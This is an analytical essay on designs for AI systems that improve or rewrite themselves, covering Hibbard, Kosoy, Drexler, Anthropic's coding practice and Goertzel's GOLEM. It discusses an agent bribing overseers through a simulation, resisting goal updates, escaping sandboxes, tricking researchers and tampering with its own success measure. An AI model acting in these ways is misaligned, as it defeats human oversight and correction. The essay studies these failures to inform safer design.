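Hibbard writes that he "cannot offer a proof" that the acting agent avoids all unintended behaviour. He argues that every sane person would give human extinction almost the lowest possible rating, so the agent will not cause it, and that the same holds for anything a large majority abhors. The argument is plausible if the simulated people and the predicted futures are accurate. He acknowledges as weaknesses that the simulated people only look at a future and do not live in it, and that human values do not meet the conditions for a utility function.

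According to *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), human values have a hierarchical structure and a single scale loses much of it, which is a reason to take the second weakness seriously. Hibbard answers in his book that a utility function can express any complete and consistent preferences, and that averaging over many people smooths out individual inconsistencies. Averaging would help with random inconsistencies, but it cannot restore a structure that every rating leaves out.

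Errors in the model are a more serious problem, because the agent may seek them out. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) points out that an agent with an imperfect model has an incentive to exploit mistakes in the model's weak parts, unless it penalizes actions whose results it cannot predict well. Hibbard's formulas contain no such penalty. If the acting agent compares 1,000 plans that are each worth 0.5, and the model overrates one of them by 0.4, the agent will pick that one. The model is also likely to be weakest where it matters most, because the learner has only watched people and human-level surrogates act, and the acting agent may be far more capable than either.

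The rule for choosing a model makes this worse by keeping only the best program. In the coin example, the fair-coin program beats the 12-bit program by only a little over 2 to 1, but the acting agent would plan as though the fair-coin program were certainly correct. The book gives an alternative formula that weighs all programs together. Hibbard notes that a computer can only approximate this formula, but it would pass the learner's uncertainty on to the acting agent.

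A long learning period reduces the errors in the model, but Tětek and colleagues showed that even a small remaining error can be very harmful in the worst case.

### Trying out an agent in the learner's model

The learner's model can also serve as a test environment. *Decision Support for Safe AI Design* (Hibbard, 2012) proposes running a new agent inside the model and letting the designers explore the result on a screen, much as meteorologists explore a simulated storm. Because the simulation is partly random, the designers would run it many times, and they could compute statistics on people's health and wealth in each future. If the agent's utility function leads to terrible outcomes, they would find out before giving the agent any power to act.

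The agent might discover from the model that it is in a simulation and that people will look at the results. It could then leave them a message offering to work for them in the real world if they alter the simulation in its favour. Hibbard takes three precautions:

- The utility function refers only to the simulated world.
- Nothing after a fixed end time counts towards the agent's utility.
- Nobody looks at the simulation until it has finished.

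A bribe would then come too late to benefit the agent. The cut-off distorts the agent's behaviour shortly before the end, so the designers should set the end time well beyond the period they care about. Hibbard does not claim to have settled these questions completely. He thinks the greatest risk is that users may be tempted to let the system act in the real world on their behalf.

In this version, the test also cannot show designers what the agent would do in the real world where its model is wrong. The agent predicts the simulated world with the same model that generates it, so its predictions are as good as they can be. Designers could still use the test to discover a badly chosen utility function.

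### When to hand over

In the book, the designers choose how long a history the learner gets and how much computing power it has. Hibbard points out that these choices give them some control over the accuracy of the acting agent's initial utility function. He later suggests estimating the errors in the model and the utility function, and delaying handover until the errors fall below a preset threshold.

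This is the design's main protection against early mistakes, since it makes the agent wait to act until it knows enough. The model's errors are hard to measure, though. Designers can hide the last month of the history from the learner and check how well the model predicts it, but they would learn little from this about how people would respond to an agent unlike anything in the history.

Hibbard wants the acting agent to keep updating its environment model after handover, perhaps at every step, and asks whether it should also relearn people's values and recompute its utility function. If it doesn't, it will go on serving values that people no longer hold. If it does, its utility function can drift, and the proofs that agents preserve their goals do not apply, because the change would be part of the program rather than an action the agent chooses.

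The 2012 paper does not eliminate either risk. In the book, Hibbard decides that updating is necessary, and asks whether anyone would want today's world run according to the prejudices of past centuries. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes the drawback of updating. Agents with a preprogrammed reward function are much less prone to hijack their reward, but when an agent learns the function during operation, the learning can be corrupted instead.

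Updating also gives the agent a reason to delete the scheduled updates from its program, as Everitt and colleagues noted of agents meant to learn their goals gradually. Hibbard calls this an inconsistency between the agent's utility function and its definition. A longer learning period improves the first utility function, so there is less to correct later, but the agent still has a reason to resist the remaining corrections.

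### Self-modification in the book

To remove this inconsistency, Hibbard replaces the acting agent with one that learns a model of its own results. It scores the outcome of each past action by the values people held just before that action, and learns to predict the score of the next one. The scoring standard therefore changes as people's values change. Because the agent also learns the procedure for updating its values, it has less reason to resist the updates.

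When the standard can change, the agent again has an incentive to change people, so it compares how people rate the same events before and after an action. If the action raises their ratings from 0.5 to 0.8, the agent sets the action's value to 0. Hibbard offers three versions of the test, which forbid any rise, a rise on average, or an upward trend. None of them separates good changes in people from bad ones, so a music course that taught people to enjoy concerts could fail just as a drug could.

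The book also contains a proof that an idealised agent will not modify itself. The proof assumes that the agent has enough computing power to evaluate every option exactly, that the environment can affect it only through its observations, and that it changes its policy only for a strict improvement. Under the last condition, the agent keeps its current policy when another is equally good. Everitt and colleagues had identified such ties as the gap in Hibbard's earlier proof. Hibbard accepts that no real agent meets the first two conditions, and that the proof does not cover his self-modelling agent.

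For real agents, Hibbard relies on restrictions and incentives. The agent's possible actions should not include directly editing its program. It could still build another agent to do the editing, much like the proxy Omohundro described. Hibbard thinks such indirect routes are too subtle to filter out, so he tries to remove the motive for them. The program should accept faster algorithms and extra hardware, and contain functions that check them by proof or by trials on sample inputs.

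The agent decides whether to use these checks. Hibbard leaves them optional because a compulsory check would be one more rule that the agent might have reason to delete. But this means nothing outside the agent stops an unchecked change. If the agent wrongly predicts that a check is unnecessary, it can skip the check that would have revealed the mistake.

The book finally divides the period after handover into two stages. In the first, designers impose improvements on the agent, and even damage it, so that it learns how such changes affect its results. The agent may choose its own modifications only in the second stage, after it has gained this experience. But the imposed changes are early modifications too, and the plan includes no way to reverse one that goes wrong.

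### Comparison with *Human Compatible*

The Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the 2012 paper its Turing Prize (Hobson, 2012, *Bill Hibbard Awarded Turing Prize*). In *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, Hibbard (2019) called the paper "largely forgotten". He was responding to *Human Compatible*, a book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and thought the book's similar ideas vindicated his own.

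Russell's book proposes that a machine should aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what they are, and learn them from human behaviour. Hibbard finds all three principles in his own design. The acting agent maximises people's modelled ratings, the system knows nothing about those ratings until it has a model, and the model comes from observing people. He also considers it a weakness of his paper that it did not refer to research on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from behaviour.

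Hibbard's design matches Russell's recommendations least well on uncertainty. Russell recommends always leaving some probability for any logically possible preferences, and Hibbard replies that his agent does this through Bayesian logic. The learner does so while it compares programs, but after handover the acting agent keeps a single program and gives no probability to preferences that this program rules out until the next update. An agent that is no longer uncertain about what people want has less reason to wait or ask before it does something irreversible.

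### What the design costs

The 2019 note calls the agent "finitely computable" but "not practically computable". The search for a model is only part of the computation. Before each action, the acting agent must also simulate a great many futures and, to rate each one, simulate an interview about it with everyone on the list. In the book, Hibbard suggests taking random samples of futures and splitting the model into smaller modules, such as a separate model for conversation with each person. Each shortcut adds errors that the two propositions do not cover.

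The book's final design has eight main parts, including the self-model and the test for manipulation. Hibbard says he has an ethical obligation to point out this complexity, and expects a proposal of this kind to contain errors. He thinks the chances of proving the design ethical are very low, and recommends estimating and reducing the risk of failure instead.

The learner also has to observe people closely enough to predict how they would rate any conceivable future. Hibbard calls the design "intrusive and manipulative", but thinks any superhuman AI would probably be the same. He is more concerned about whose interests it serves. The same formulas would work if the list of people contained only a company's shareholders, or one person.

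The book suggests that people could consent to observation in return for having their values counted, and describes two ways of opting out. Someone could refuse to talk to a surrogate while the learner still watched and modelled them, so their values would count but might be represented less accurately. Or they could ask the learner to leave them out altogether, except where they appeared in other people's lives. Their values would then have no direct influence on the acting agent, and Hibbard notes that their only protection would be other people's compassion.

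## Letting a sandboxed learner write the code of a later agent

Hibbard's learner passes a model of the world to an agent whose program the designers have already written. A more ambitious scheme lets the learner write that program too. The learner works in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep what runs inside it from affecting anything outside. It can write, run and improve code there, but it cannot use the code on the outside world. A separate agent, which starts later, uses the finished code to act in the outside world.

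The scheme relies on the difference between an agent changing through training and an agent writing a program. *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?*, a paper on AI agents that design other agents, compares training to reading a book. The reader becomes a different person in a sense, but nobody would say the reader has designed a human being. An agent designs another agent by writing it down, as it might write a poem. Training changes an agent immediately, whereas a written program does nothing until someone runs it, so engineers can copy, test or delete it first.

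### From the sandbox to the robot

For the vacuum cleaner, the scheme might go like this:

1. Engineers give the learner some simulated flats, sensor recordings from real flats, and a rule for scoring trial runs.
2. The learner writes a cleaning program and runs it in the simulated flats.
3. It drops programs that score badly and edits those that score well, for as long as the engineers allow.
4. The engineers stop the learner and take its best program out of the sandbox.
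5. They install this program in a real robot, which then acts for the first time.

The learner can write code and make a first judgement of it, but it lacks the other two powers described in the first section, which are acting on the world and installing code there. If its programs drive simulated robots off staircases, the only result is a list of programs to delete.

This protection is weaker if the learner is also allowed to rewrite itself inside the sandbox. For example, it might edit its search routine and stop trying unfamiliar designs. This mistake is harder to detect than one in a program, which tends to lower the program's score. The learner would still deliver programs, perhaps quite good ones, and the only sign of the mistake may be the absence of programs it would otherwise have written.

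### Kosoy's agents that learn by running programs

The "metacognitive agents" in Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* have the main parts of this scheme, although Kosoy has not proposed exactly this one. Besides the usual actions and observations, such an agent has an internal interface through which it can run any program and see the output. Kosoy has also described the design as a core, which is a fixed learning algorithm, and an envelope, which is a computer on which the core runs programs. The agent can fill the envelope with better and better code, but it never rewrites the core, so any mathematical guarantee about the core continues to apply.

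In her simplest model, the agent does all its learning about programs before any contact with the outside world. It can compute what its beliefs predict after any series of actions, so it can simulate a disastrous action any number of times. It uses these simulations to look for a simplified description of the world that makes planning manageable. For instance, the description might mark certain actions as safe in each situation, with a guarantee that an agent taking only those actions loses nothing in the long run. A second algorithm then uses this description to act in the world.

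Kosoy thinks it would be more realistic for the two algorithms to run side by side. The agent could then apply the first one to everything it has observed, and use a good description as soon as its observations support one. There would no longer be a clean separation between a stage that only computes and a stage that acts.

The main gain is in planning, where a simplified description, when one exists, can let the agent avoid the NP-hardness that traps cause. The agent may also use what it learns about programs to improve how it learns. Kosoy's formal condition for this kind of self-improvement is that when a hypothesis is true, the agent should be able to both learn it and exploit it in all its later learning.

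*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* compares this approach with logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. Logical induction learns from a fixed sequence of theorems, which Kosoy expects to be astronomically inefficient. A metacognitive agent would choose which programs to run, so it could concentrate on those relevant to its goals.

These are plans for a theory, and much of the mathematics is still missing. According to a later note on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, there are more open problems ready to work on than researchers to take them. Kosoy expects the first version of a well-designed AI system to use an algorithm whose guarantees are already close to the best possible. Further gains from self-improvement would then come mostly from fitting that algorithm to the hardware it runs on. Each gain would speed up the search for the next, but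 the best possible implementation sets a limit. She leaves open whether improvement could be exponential for a while before reaching it.

### What tests in the sandbox can establish

A learner can run programs to find out what follows from its beliefs about the world, but this doesn't show whether those beliefs are true. In the two-environment example from the first section, a sandboxed learner could leave the sandbox with a perfect plan for each environment and still not know which one it was in. To address this, Kosoy proposes that the agent learn about the physical world whenever it can do so easily.

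Real tests are also limited in number. Suppose a cleaning program fails in 5% of real flats, and the sandbox contains 20 simulated flats that are a fair sample of them. The program passes in all 20 with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If the learner writes ten such programs and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one passes in all 20 is about 99%. A learner that tries many programs and keeps the best will therefore often keep one that passed by luck.

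A modest number of extra tests solves this problem. With 90 flats, a single faulty program has about a 1% chance of passing. If the learner writes a thousand faulty programs, about 225 flats are enough to keep the chance that any of them passes below 1%. But these figures depend on the flats being a fair sample. If none of the simulated flats has a staircase, the tests will not reveal that a program drives off staircases, however many are run.

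Two experiments in *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, illustrate the difference. In one experiment, Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. According to Anthropic, a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Only speed and correctness count in this task, and the model can measure both by running the code.

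In the other experiment, agents based on Claude worked on an open research problem, roughly whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. However, the result did not transfer cleanly to models the size Anthropic uses in its products. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and a very high score under those rules was not enough to show that the method would work elsewhere.

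Neither experiment tested a full handover from a sandboxed learner to an acting agent, but they suggest that such a learner could be extremely good at whatever the sandbox measures. This makes gaps in the measurements more serious.

### Keeping the learner inside

The scheme also assumes that the sandbox works. Kosoy worries that a powerful learner might simulate other intelligent agents as it reasons, and that some of these might have harmful aims. She calls these daemons. A daemon could exploit a software flaw to break out of the program that contains it, or affect the world through a physical side effect of the computation.

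She suggests that homomorphic encryption, which allows calculation on encrypted data without decrypting it, could in theory eliminate this danger. The hardware running the learner would handle only encrypted data, and the engineers would keep the key far from that hardware. The protection works only if the encryption is unbreakable, even by a quantum computer, and physics allows no more powerful kind of computation that the learner could use.

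This approach makes the system much slower, and Kosoy fears that it could leave a safe system unable to compete with unsafe ones. As an alternative, she proposes a mathematical proof, covering the software, the hardware and their immediate surroundings, that nothing inside can break the software and that very little information can leave except through the permitted channels. She thinks it is probably physically impossible to reduce that leak to zero.

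In 2026, AI models reached real systems from test environments that developers had meant to be isolated. Ordinary sandboxes are much weaker than the ones Kosoy has in mind, so engineers cannot assume that a learner's mistakes will stay inside the sandbox.

In this scheme, the code that the learner writes for the later agent is meant to leave the sandbox. Even a perfect sandbox does not check what leaves by the permitted route, so encryption would not stop a fault or a harmful aim that the learner had written into that code.

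### Can a system write code without replacing its own?

A simpler restriction would let an AI system act from the start and write code, but never replace its own program. Contributors to an online forum have argued about whether this restriction means anything.

The proposed system has three parts: one answers questions, one chooses among options, and a database holds the system's beliefs. The question-answering part may write code and store it in the database, but the choosing part never receives an option that would alter the system's program or change its beliefs in an unapproved way. The system could still improve by adding to a collection of reasoning methods. A filter might accept the method "estimate the probability of P and, if it is at least 90%, estimate the probability of Q given P", but reject "set the probability of P to 0".

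Under this restriction, the system could not repair its own bugs, though it might report them. The proposer thought this a small loss, because it would be surprising if a program with too many bugs for people to fix still worked well enough to fix them all without adding new ones.

Other contributors objected that the system could write a completely different program, start it and then switch itself off. If it could not switch itself off, it could simulate the new program and follow its output. This might be slower than real self-modification, but it would lead to much the same problems.

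The proposer answered by comparing the system to a web page. A page that can only calculate may simulate a whole new browser, but the real browser still controls the screen, files and network. The page becomes dangerous if it can also start new programs on the computer. Similarly, a simulated successor can affect the world only through the channels the original system controls. The original system should therefore be denied both permission to start programs with their own outside access and full control over its inputs and outputs.

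This answer works well for a system that only calculates, but less well for one that acts. If a robot controls its own wheels and can choose to obey a simulated program, that program can control the wheels. The designers would have to limit what the wheels can do, whichever program controls them. Omohundro's examples of a proxy agent and an interpreted layer on top of the original code rely on the same weakness.

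A system can also trick people into helping it. Critics in the forum discussion pointed out that web pages already persuade users to install harmful programs, and that a fake browser could probably fool most people. The proposer suggested training the researchers to recognise such tricks, or having them look only at outputs that the system cannot choose. For example, software could read the probability of a mathematical conjecture directly from the system's beliefs instead of letting the system report it. Another contributor noted that this fails if the system can delete parts of its memory, because it could then change its beliefs. The proposer would also forbid the system from deleting its memory.

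The most serious objection came from a critic who argued that a system with human-like abilities has to write code that it later uses to think, because no fixed program working on a passive store of facts could learn so much. In that case, the collection of reasoning methods is a growing program. The system's original code stays the same, but most of its behaviour comes from code it has written, and some of that code might come to act like a separate mind with other goals. The proposer hoped that a filter could reject every invalid method, as proof-checking software rejects every invalid proof. The critic replied that browser makers have to keep patching their sandboxes against human hackers, and that judging how thousands of pieces of AI-written code interact would be harder.

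The comparison with proof checking works best for methods whose validity follows from their form. It helps much less with a method such as "dark patches on the floor are rugs", which may be right in one flat but cause a robot to fall down the stairs in another. Preventing a system from replacing its program therefore protects its initial code, including any checks in it, but not everything that determines its behaviour.

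### The handover

In the sandbox scheme, the engineers can delete everything until they install the learner's program. After that, they can still replace the program if they have kept the old one, but they cannot undo what it has done, such as pulling a hose loose and flooding the flat below. A more capable program might also protect its goals, as Omohundro expected, and resist being replaced.

A long trial does not remove this risk. The agent constructed by Tětek and colleagues would get a perfect score in a 400-step sandbox trial, because it fails only after about 460 steps.

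Kosoy has described a condition under which a series of handovers, each to a more powerful learner, would be safe. The first learner must rarely fall into traps when it starts with no experience, and each later one must rarely fall into traps once it has learned from its predecessor's observations. Each learner can then safely explore a new layer of reality because earlier learners have studied the layers below. A sandboxed learner must therefore find out enough for its successor to recognise a trap before reaching it.

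This condition depends on the world as much as on the design, and no test inside the sandbox can show that it holds. Kosoy proposed it partly to explain how humanity has avoided disaster so far. A critic objected that people avoid nuclear war by thinking about it, because they can't safely learn about it by trial and error, and doubted that the world happens to meet the condition. Kosoy replied that she meant exactly this kind of case, where people know from earlier experience that nuclear war is a bad idea without having to start one. They still disagreed about whether an AI system will always have such knowledge in time.

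She also has a more direct proposal for self-modification. At first, the AI system would only suggest changes to itself, and a human adviser would decide whether to accept them. The system would have to explain in ordinary language why each change was safe and useful. To keep these explanations honest, it would draw them from the range of explanations the adviser might have written unaided.

The adviser's understanding then limits the system. In a discussion of Kosoy's work, a critic gave the example of an AI system that plans to build a nuclear reactor when its adviser does not know how reactors work. Kosoy suggested that advisers keep a diary of their reasoning, which the system would learn to imitate along with their actions. An adviser would not build a reactor without first reading an explanation of reactors, so neither would the system. This might work for plans that an adviser could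 come to understand, but it would exclude any improvement to the code that no adviser could have explained, which may include some of the most valuable ones.

The new agent can also start with limited freedom. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes an expanding safety envelope, in which an agent begins with a set of actions already known to be safe and may discover more by exploring them. A robot allowed to cross a low doorstep could learn how its edge sensor responds to a drop, and later use the sensor to stop before the stairs. The agent's performance would be compared only with the best performance possible using safe actions it can discover in this way. If it has to consider a wide range of possible worlds, it can identify new safe actions only approximately. Kosoy thinks that optimal behaviour probably cannot be guaranteed for an agent that sometimes takes risks.

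### Development by separate services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler offers a different way to avoid self-modification. He argues that AI systems can automate AI development, and so could improve AI technology rapidly, without any one of them transforming itself. Separate AI services can each perform one research and development task, such as proposing a design, training a model or testing it. These services produce a new system without changing themselves.

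One service might write the vacuum cleaner's navigation programs, another might build simulated flats, and a third might run the tests. None of them needs a goal about what happens to the robot afterwards or the ability to install a program on it.

The strongest objection is that the services may together form a self-improving system. If system A improves system B, B improves C, and C improves A, the loop has rewritten itself even though no single system has. Competition could also lead companies to remove the people who slow the loop down, or to merge the services into a single agent that works faster.

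Drexler accepts that such development would be recursive and could be very fast. He replies that neither speed nor recursion requires a single agent with its own goals, and that people can decide what the services build and how anyone uses the results without approving every technical step. His argument counters the claim that fast improvement must come from a self-transforming agent. It is less convincing as a prediction, because it shows only that developers could keep the services separate, not that they will.

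Splitting a system into separate services also does not prevent faults from spreading. If the coding service writes the next version of the testing service, a fault in the coding service can weaken the tests that its own later code has to pass, just as it could in a program that edits itself. Whether a fault can spread this way depends on which services can change the code of others.

### What developers do now

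Anthropic already uses its models to write much of the code for later ones. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

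All these figures are self-reported, and some rely on Anthropic's own models. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, but another copy of Claude judged which sessions had succeeded. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that people produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

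This practice differs from the sandbox scheme because Claude does some of its work on running systems. When a routine upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time on the running jobs and found the cause in about two hours, instead of the usual two to three days. In a sandbox, it would have needed a copy of the cluster that reproduced the fault.

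People still decide what to build and which results to trust, though Anthropic has some evidence that their advantage in making such decisions is shrinking. It took 129 moments when a researcher had followed an unhelpful line of investigation and asked several models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, judged that the best model of November 2025 suggested a better next step than the researcher's 51% of the time, and the best model of April 2026 did so 64% of the time. Because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong, these figures do not show that the models have better judgement than researchers overall.

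The main safeguard is review before code is merged. Der Spiegel (2026) reports that Anthropic's developers have to check AI-written code line by line because the AI too often invents something that does not work. An expert in the same article calls verification "the real gap" on the way to autonomous systems. Many Anthropic staff, however, think that Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is now about as good.

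Anthropic also has Claude look for bugs and security flaws in proposed code changes. In a retrospective test, this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, so it is a useful addition to human review but a poor replacement for it.

The volume of code makes human review harder. Line counts may exaggerate productivity, but they do measure how much a reviewer has to read when checking every line. An engineer who used to merge 100 lines a day would now have 800 to check. Anthropic expects people to stop writing code and only review it, and acknowledges that review will hold up development if people cannot keep pace with Claude.

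*AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025) proposes building AI systems that do research with humans, rather than trying to remove people from this process. It argues that fully autonomous self-improvement without proper guidance invites misuse and misaligned goals. The paper also claims that collaboration would speed up progress in AI. That claim matters for adoption, because a company that finds its reviewers too slow could let the model that writes the code approve it as well.

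## Write-protected evaluators in Goertzel's GOLEM design

When the same model writes and approves code, one fault can affect both steps. AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed GOLEM, a design that separates the two steps. The system can replace the programs that choose its actions, predict their effects and search for better code, but not the program that scores outcomes or the one that installs changes.

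GOLEM (Goal-Oriented LEarning Meta-Architecture) is meant to prevent goal drift, in which an AI system starts with one top-level goal, gradually modifies its code, and unintentionally ends up with different goals. Goertzel (2008) described this problem in *On the Preservation of Goals in Self-Modifying AI Systems* but did not claim to have an answer. Goertzel (2010) sketched one in *Chinese Parent Theorem*. The title comes from a friend's remark that a self-modifying AI system needs a traditional Chinese parent, who watches from outside and keeps reminding it of its original goals. Goertzel (2014) developed the idea into a journal paper, *GOLEM*. Engineers could fit the design around many different AI systems.

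Goertzel calls a system steadfast if it pursues the same goals over a long period. He treats steadfastness as separate from the question of which goals the system should have.

### What each component may do

The 2010 post describes what each component does, and the permissions in the table follow from those functions. The memory manager comes from Goertzel's summary in *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021). The last column describes the strictest version of the design.

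| Component | What it reads | What it may change | Fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal evaluator | A possible future world, including the state of the system's own programs | Nothing; it returns a score | Yes |
| Historical repository | Nothing; it stores past actions, internal states and observations | Nothing | Structure yes, contents no |
| Operating program | Observations | The outside world, through its actions | No |
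| Predictor | A candidate operating program and a possible future world | Nothing; it returns the probability that the program leads to that world | No |
| Searcher | A rule for scoring the kind of program wanted | Nothing; it proposes programs | No |
| Tester | A candidate predictor and the repository | Nothing; it returns a mark for the predictor | Yes |
| Metaprogram | Candidate programs and their scores | It installs searchers, predictors and operating programs, and divides computing resources among the searches | Yes |
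| Memory manager | New observations and actions | The repository's contents, by adding and deleting records | No |

The operating program acts, the searcher writes code, and the metaprogram installs it. Three components judge the code. Two of them are fixed, but the third, the predictor, has to be replaceable because a fixed one could never learn more than its designers knew at the start.

The memory manager is a weak point because it is replaceable and controls the data that the fixed tester uses. Suppose the repository holds 1,000 records, and the current predictor gets 50 of them wrong while a rival gets 30 wrong. If the memory manager deletes 40 records that only the current predictor got wrong, that predictor has 10 errors and the rival still has 30. The tester now scores the worse predictor higher, even though the tester's code hasn't changed.

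### One cycle

In the vacuum cleaner from the earlier sections, a cycle would go like this:

1. The searcher writes several predictors. The tester runs each one on the robot's past data, and the metaprogram installs the one that would have predicted best.
2. The searcher proposes new cleaning programs.
3. For each program, the predictor estimates the probability of each possible future, such as a clean flat or a broken robot.
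4. The goal evaluator scores each of these futures.
5. The metaprogram installs the program with the highest expected score.
6. The program runs the robot, and the results go into the repository.

If G(W) is the goal evaluator's score for a future world W, the value of a program P is

V(P) = Σ Pr(W | P) × G(W)

where the sum covers all the possible worlds. The probabilities come from the replaceable predictor and the scores from the fixed evaluator, so the value is only as reliable as the less reliable of the two.

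The metaprogram also looks for better searchers. It rates a searcher by the programs it finds, and the predictor rates those programs.

### How a well-tested predictor can choose the worse program

Suppose the robot has always driven at one slow speed. Its edge sensor detects the stairs 5 cm ahead, and the robot needs 2 cm to stop. The searcher proposes one program that keeps the slow speed and improves the route, and another that doubles the speed. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the fast robot needs 8 cm to stop and will go over the edge whenever it drives straight at the stairs.

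There are also two predictors. The simple predictor assumes that the edge sensor always stops the robot, as it has so far. The braking predictor accounts for speed but estimates dust slightly less accurately. On past runs, the simple predictor is right 97% of the time and the braking predictor 95%, so the metaprogram installs the simple one.

The goal evaluator gives a clean flat 1 point, a half-clean flat 0.6 and a broken robot 0.

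| Program and predictor | Clean flat | Half-clean flat | Broken robot | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, either predictor | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.80 |
| Fast, simple predictor | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0.96 |
| Fast, braking predictor | 36% | 4% | 60% | 0.38 |

The metaprogram uses the simple predictor and installs the fast program, whose true value is about 0.38. Every fixed component has worked correctly. The evaluator gave a broken robot the lowest score, and the tester chose the predictor that best fitted the record. But the robot had never driven fast, so the record could not show which predictor was right about that.

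If the robot survives its first fall, the repository gains a record that favours the braking predictor, and the metaprogram can go back to a slow program. The design can therefore correct mistakes that the system survives. It does not prevent an early error that destroys the robot or does other permanent harm the first time it happens. Such an error is most likely at the start, when the record is short and many predictors fit it about equally well.

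Searching harder can make the predictor's errors more harmful. A searcher that often finds programs the predictor overrates will look like a good searcher, so the metaprogram may keep it.

One possible remedy is to keep every predictor that does well on past data and reject any program for which their predictions conflict. This would have stopped the fast program here, but it would also block many harmless improvements early on, when the predictions conflict for almost anything new.

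### Why the goals should persist

Goertzel's argument for steadfastness requires the goal to include preserving the architecture. Suppose a program would overwrite the goal evaluator, or persuade an engineer to do it. The evaluator gives a low score to futures without the original architecture, so the metaprogram installs a different program. The architecture survives that cycle, and the same reasoning applies to the next.

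He thought it very likely that someone could prove this by also assuming that the goal evaluator works correctly and that nobody interferes with the hardware. He had a partial proof when he published the post, and offered the theorem as a conjecture.

The fixed code can't be changed in the normal way, because the metaprogram has no procedure for replacing itself or the evaluator. The system also has the goal of preserving this code, which is meant to discourage it from making changes indirectly, such as through the proxy agents that Omohundro described.

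How much the goal of keeping the architecture helps depends on its weight in the score. If cleanliness makes up nine tenths of the score and keeping the architecture one tenth, a safe program that gets the flat 70% clean scores 0.73. A program that gets it 85% clean but has an even chance of destroying the architecture scores 0.815, so the metaprogram installs it. A stricter rule could score futures by cleanliness alone but give 0 to any future without the architecture. The risky program would then score 0.425, against 0.7 for the safe one. But a program with only a 1% chance of destroying the architecture would score about 0.84 and be installed, and such risks add up over many installations.

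The argument also depends on the predictor recognising which programs threaten the architecture. A correct evaluator and untouched hardware don't guarantee this. An early record is unlikely to include a program damaging the evaluator, so the tester cannot check whether a predictor would predict such damage.

A commenter on the post thought Goertzel should first prove that the system would not "wirehead" itself, meaning tamper with its own measure of success. Goertzel replied that it could do so only by modifying the architecture or the goal evaluator, so a proof that these stay the same would be enough. Such a proof seems insufficient. If the robot tapes over its dust sensor, the repository fills with clean readings, and a predictor that forecasts a clean floor will do well in the tester's checks. The evaluator then gives full marks for a clean floor although the real floor is still dirty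 and the architecture is intact.

Goertzel started from AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's goal of proving that an AI system will try to maximise its goal function given its beliefs, and will keep doing so as it modifies itself. Such a proof would cover the system's reasoning but not the physical results. It could hold even for a vacuum cleaner that tries to keep floors clean but drives off the stairs because it wrongly believes the fast program is safe.

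### The goal evaluator as the harder problem

Goertzel suspected that preserving a formally defined goal is fairly easy once designers restrict self-modification. He thought it much harder to build a goal evaluator that updates the goal as the world changes while preserving the goal's original spirit, because people disagree about what that spirit is.

Engineers could build the evaluator the same way, with a second evaluator, which Goertzel calls the Chinese grandparent, setting its goals. The series has to end somewhere, perhaps with a human, some fixed code or a computer-generated aggregate of what people want. The last option would let the goal follow human values, but Goertzel expected people's desires to change as they dealt with a superhuman AI system, so the system would evolve away from the goals people have now. Hibbard faced the same difficulty when he decided that his agent must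 keep relearning people's values.

Another commenter objected that any goal more elaborate than survival will eventually break down in a complex, changing world. Goertzel was inclined to agree about the long run, but thought designing for the medium term was still worthwhile.

### What the later paper adds

The 2014 paper does not prove the theorem either, but it offers what Goertzel calls "an informal but careful argument" that GOLEM may be able to preserve its initial goals while radically improving its intelligence. He aims for systems that are probably beneficial and almost surely not destructive. The design now includes a powerful specialised AI program that estimates probabilities. This program could make the predictor more accurate, but it would still depend on what the record contains.

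The later work also widens the definition of steadfastness to include a system that stops acting altogether. This makes sense as a safety property, since a system that has stopped cannot pursue the wrong goal, but it means that a broken machine also counts as steadfast.

Goertzel considers GOLEM more practical than Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which he calls obviously infeasible, because GOLEM could use ordinary trial-and-error methods to search for programs. He acknowledged in 2010 that he did not know how much one would have to assume about these methods to prove anything interesting about the system.

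In 2021, Goertzel distinguished a fixed GOLEM, whose metaprogram, tester, goal evaluator and repository structure never change, from an adaptive one, in which everything may change with experience. He thinks the fixed version is easier to prove safe. The adaptive version can learn more, and it doesn't leave an advanced system permanently constrained by much less intelligent designers. But it gives up the fixed evaluator, which is the design's main protection.

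Goertzel wrote in the same work that researchers would have to deal with other, possibly harder problems before implementing anything like GOLEM. *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023), an overview of the successor to OpenCog, calls GOLEM "one very simplified way" to think about AI systems that revise their source code. It adds that how goals evolve in such systems is "not at all well understood". The case for GOLEM therefore relies on argument and is not supported by a theorem or an experiment.

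### Pursuing another goal with the evaluator intact

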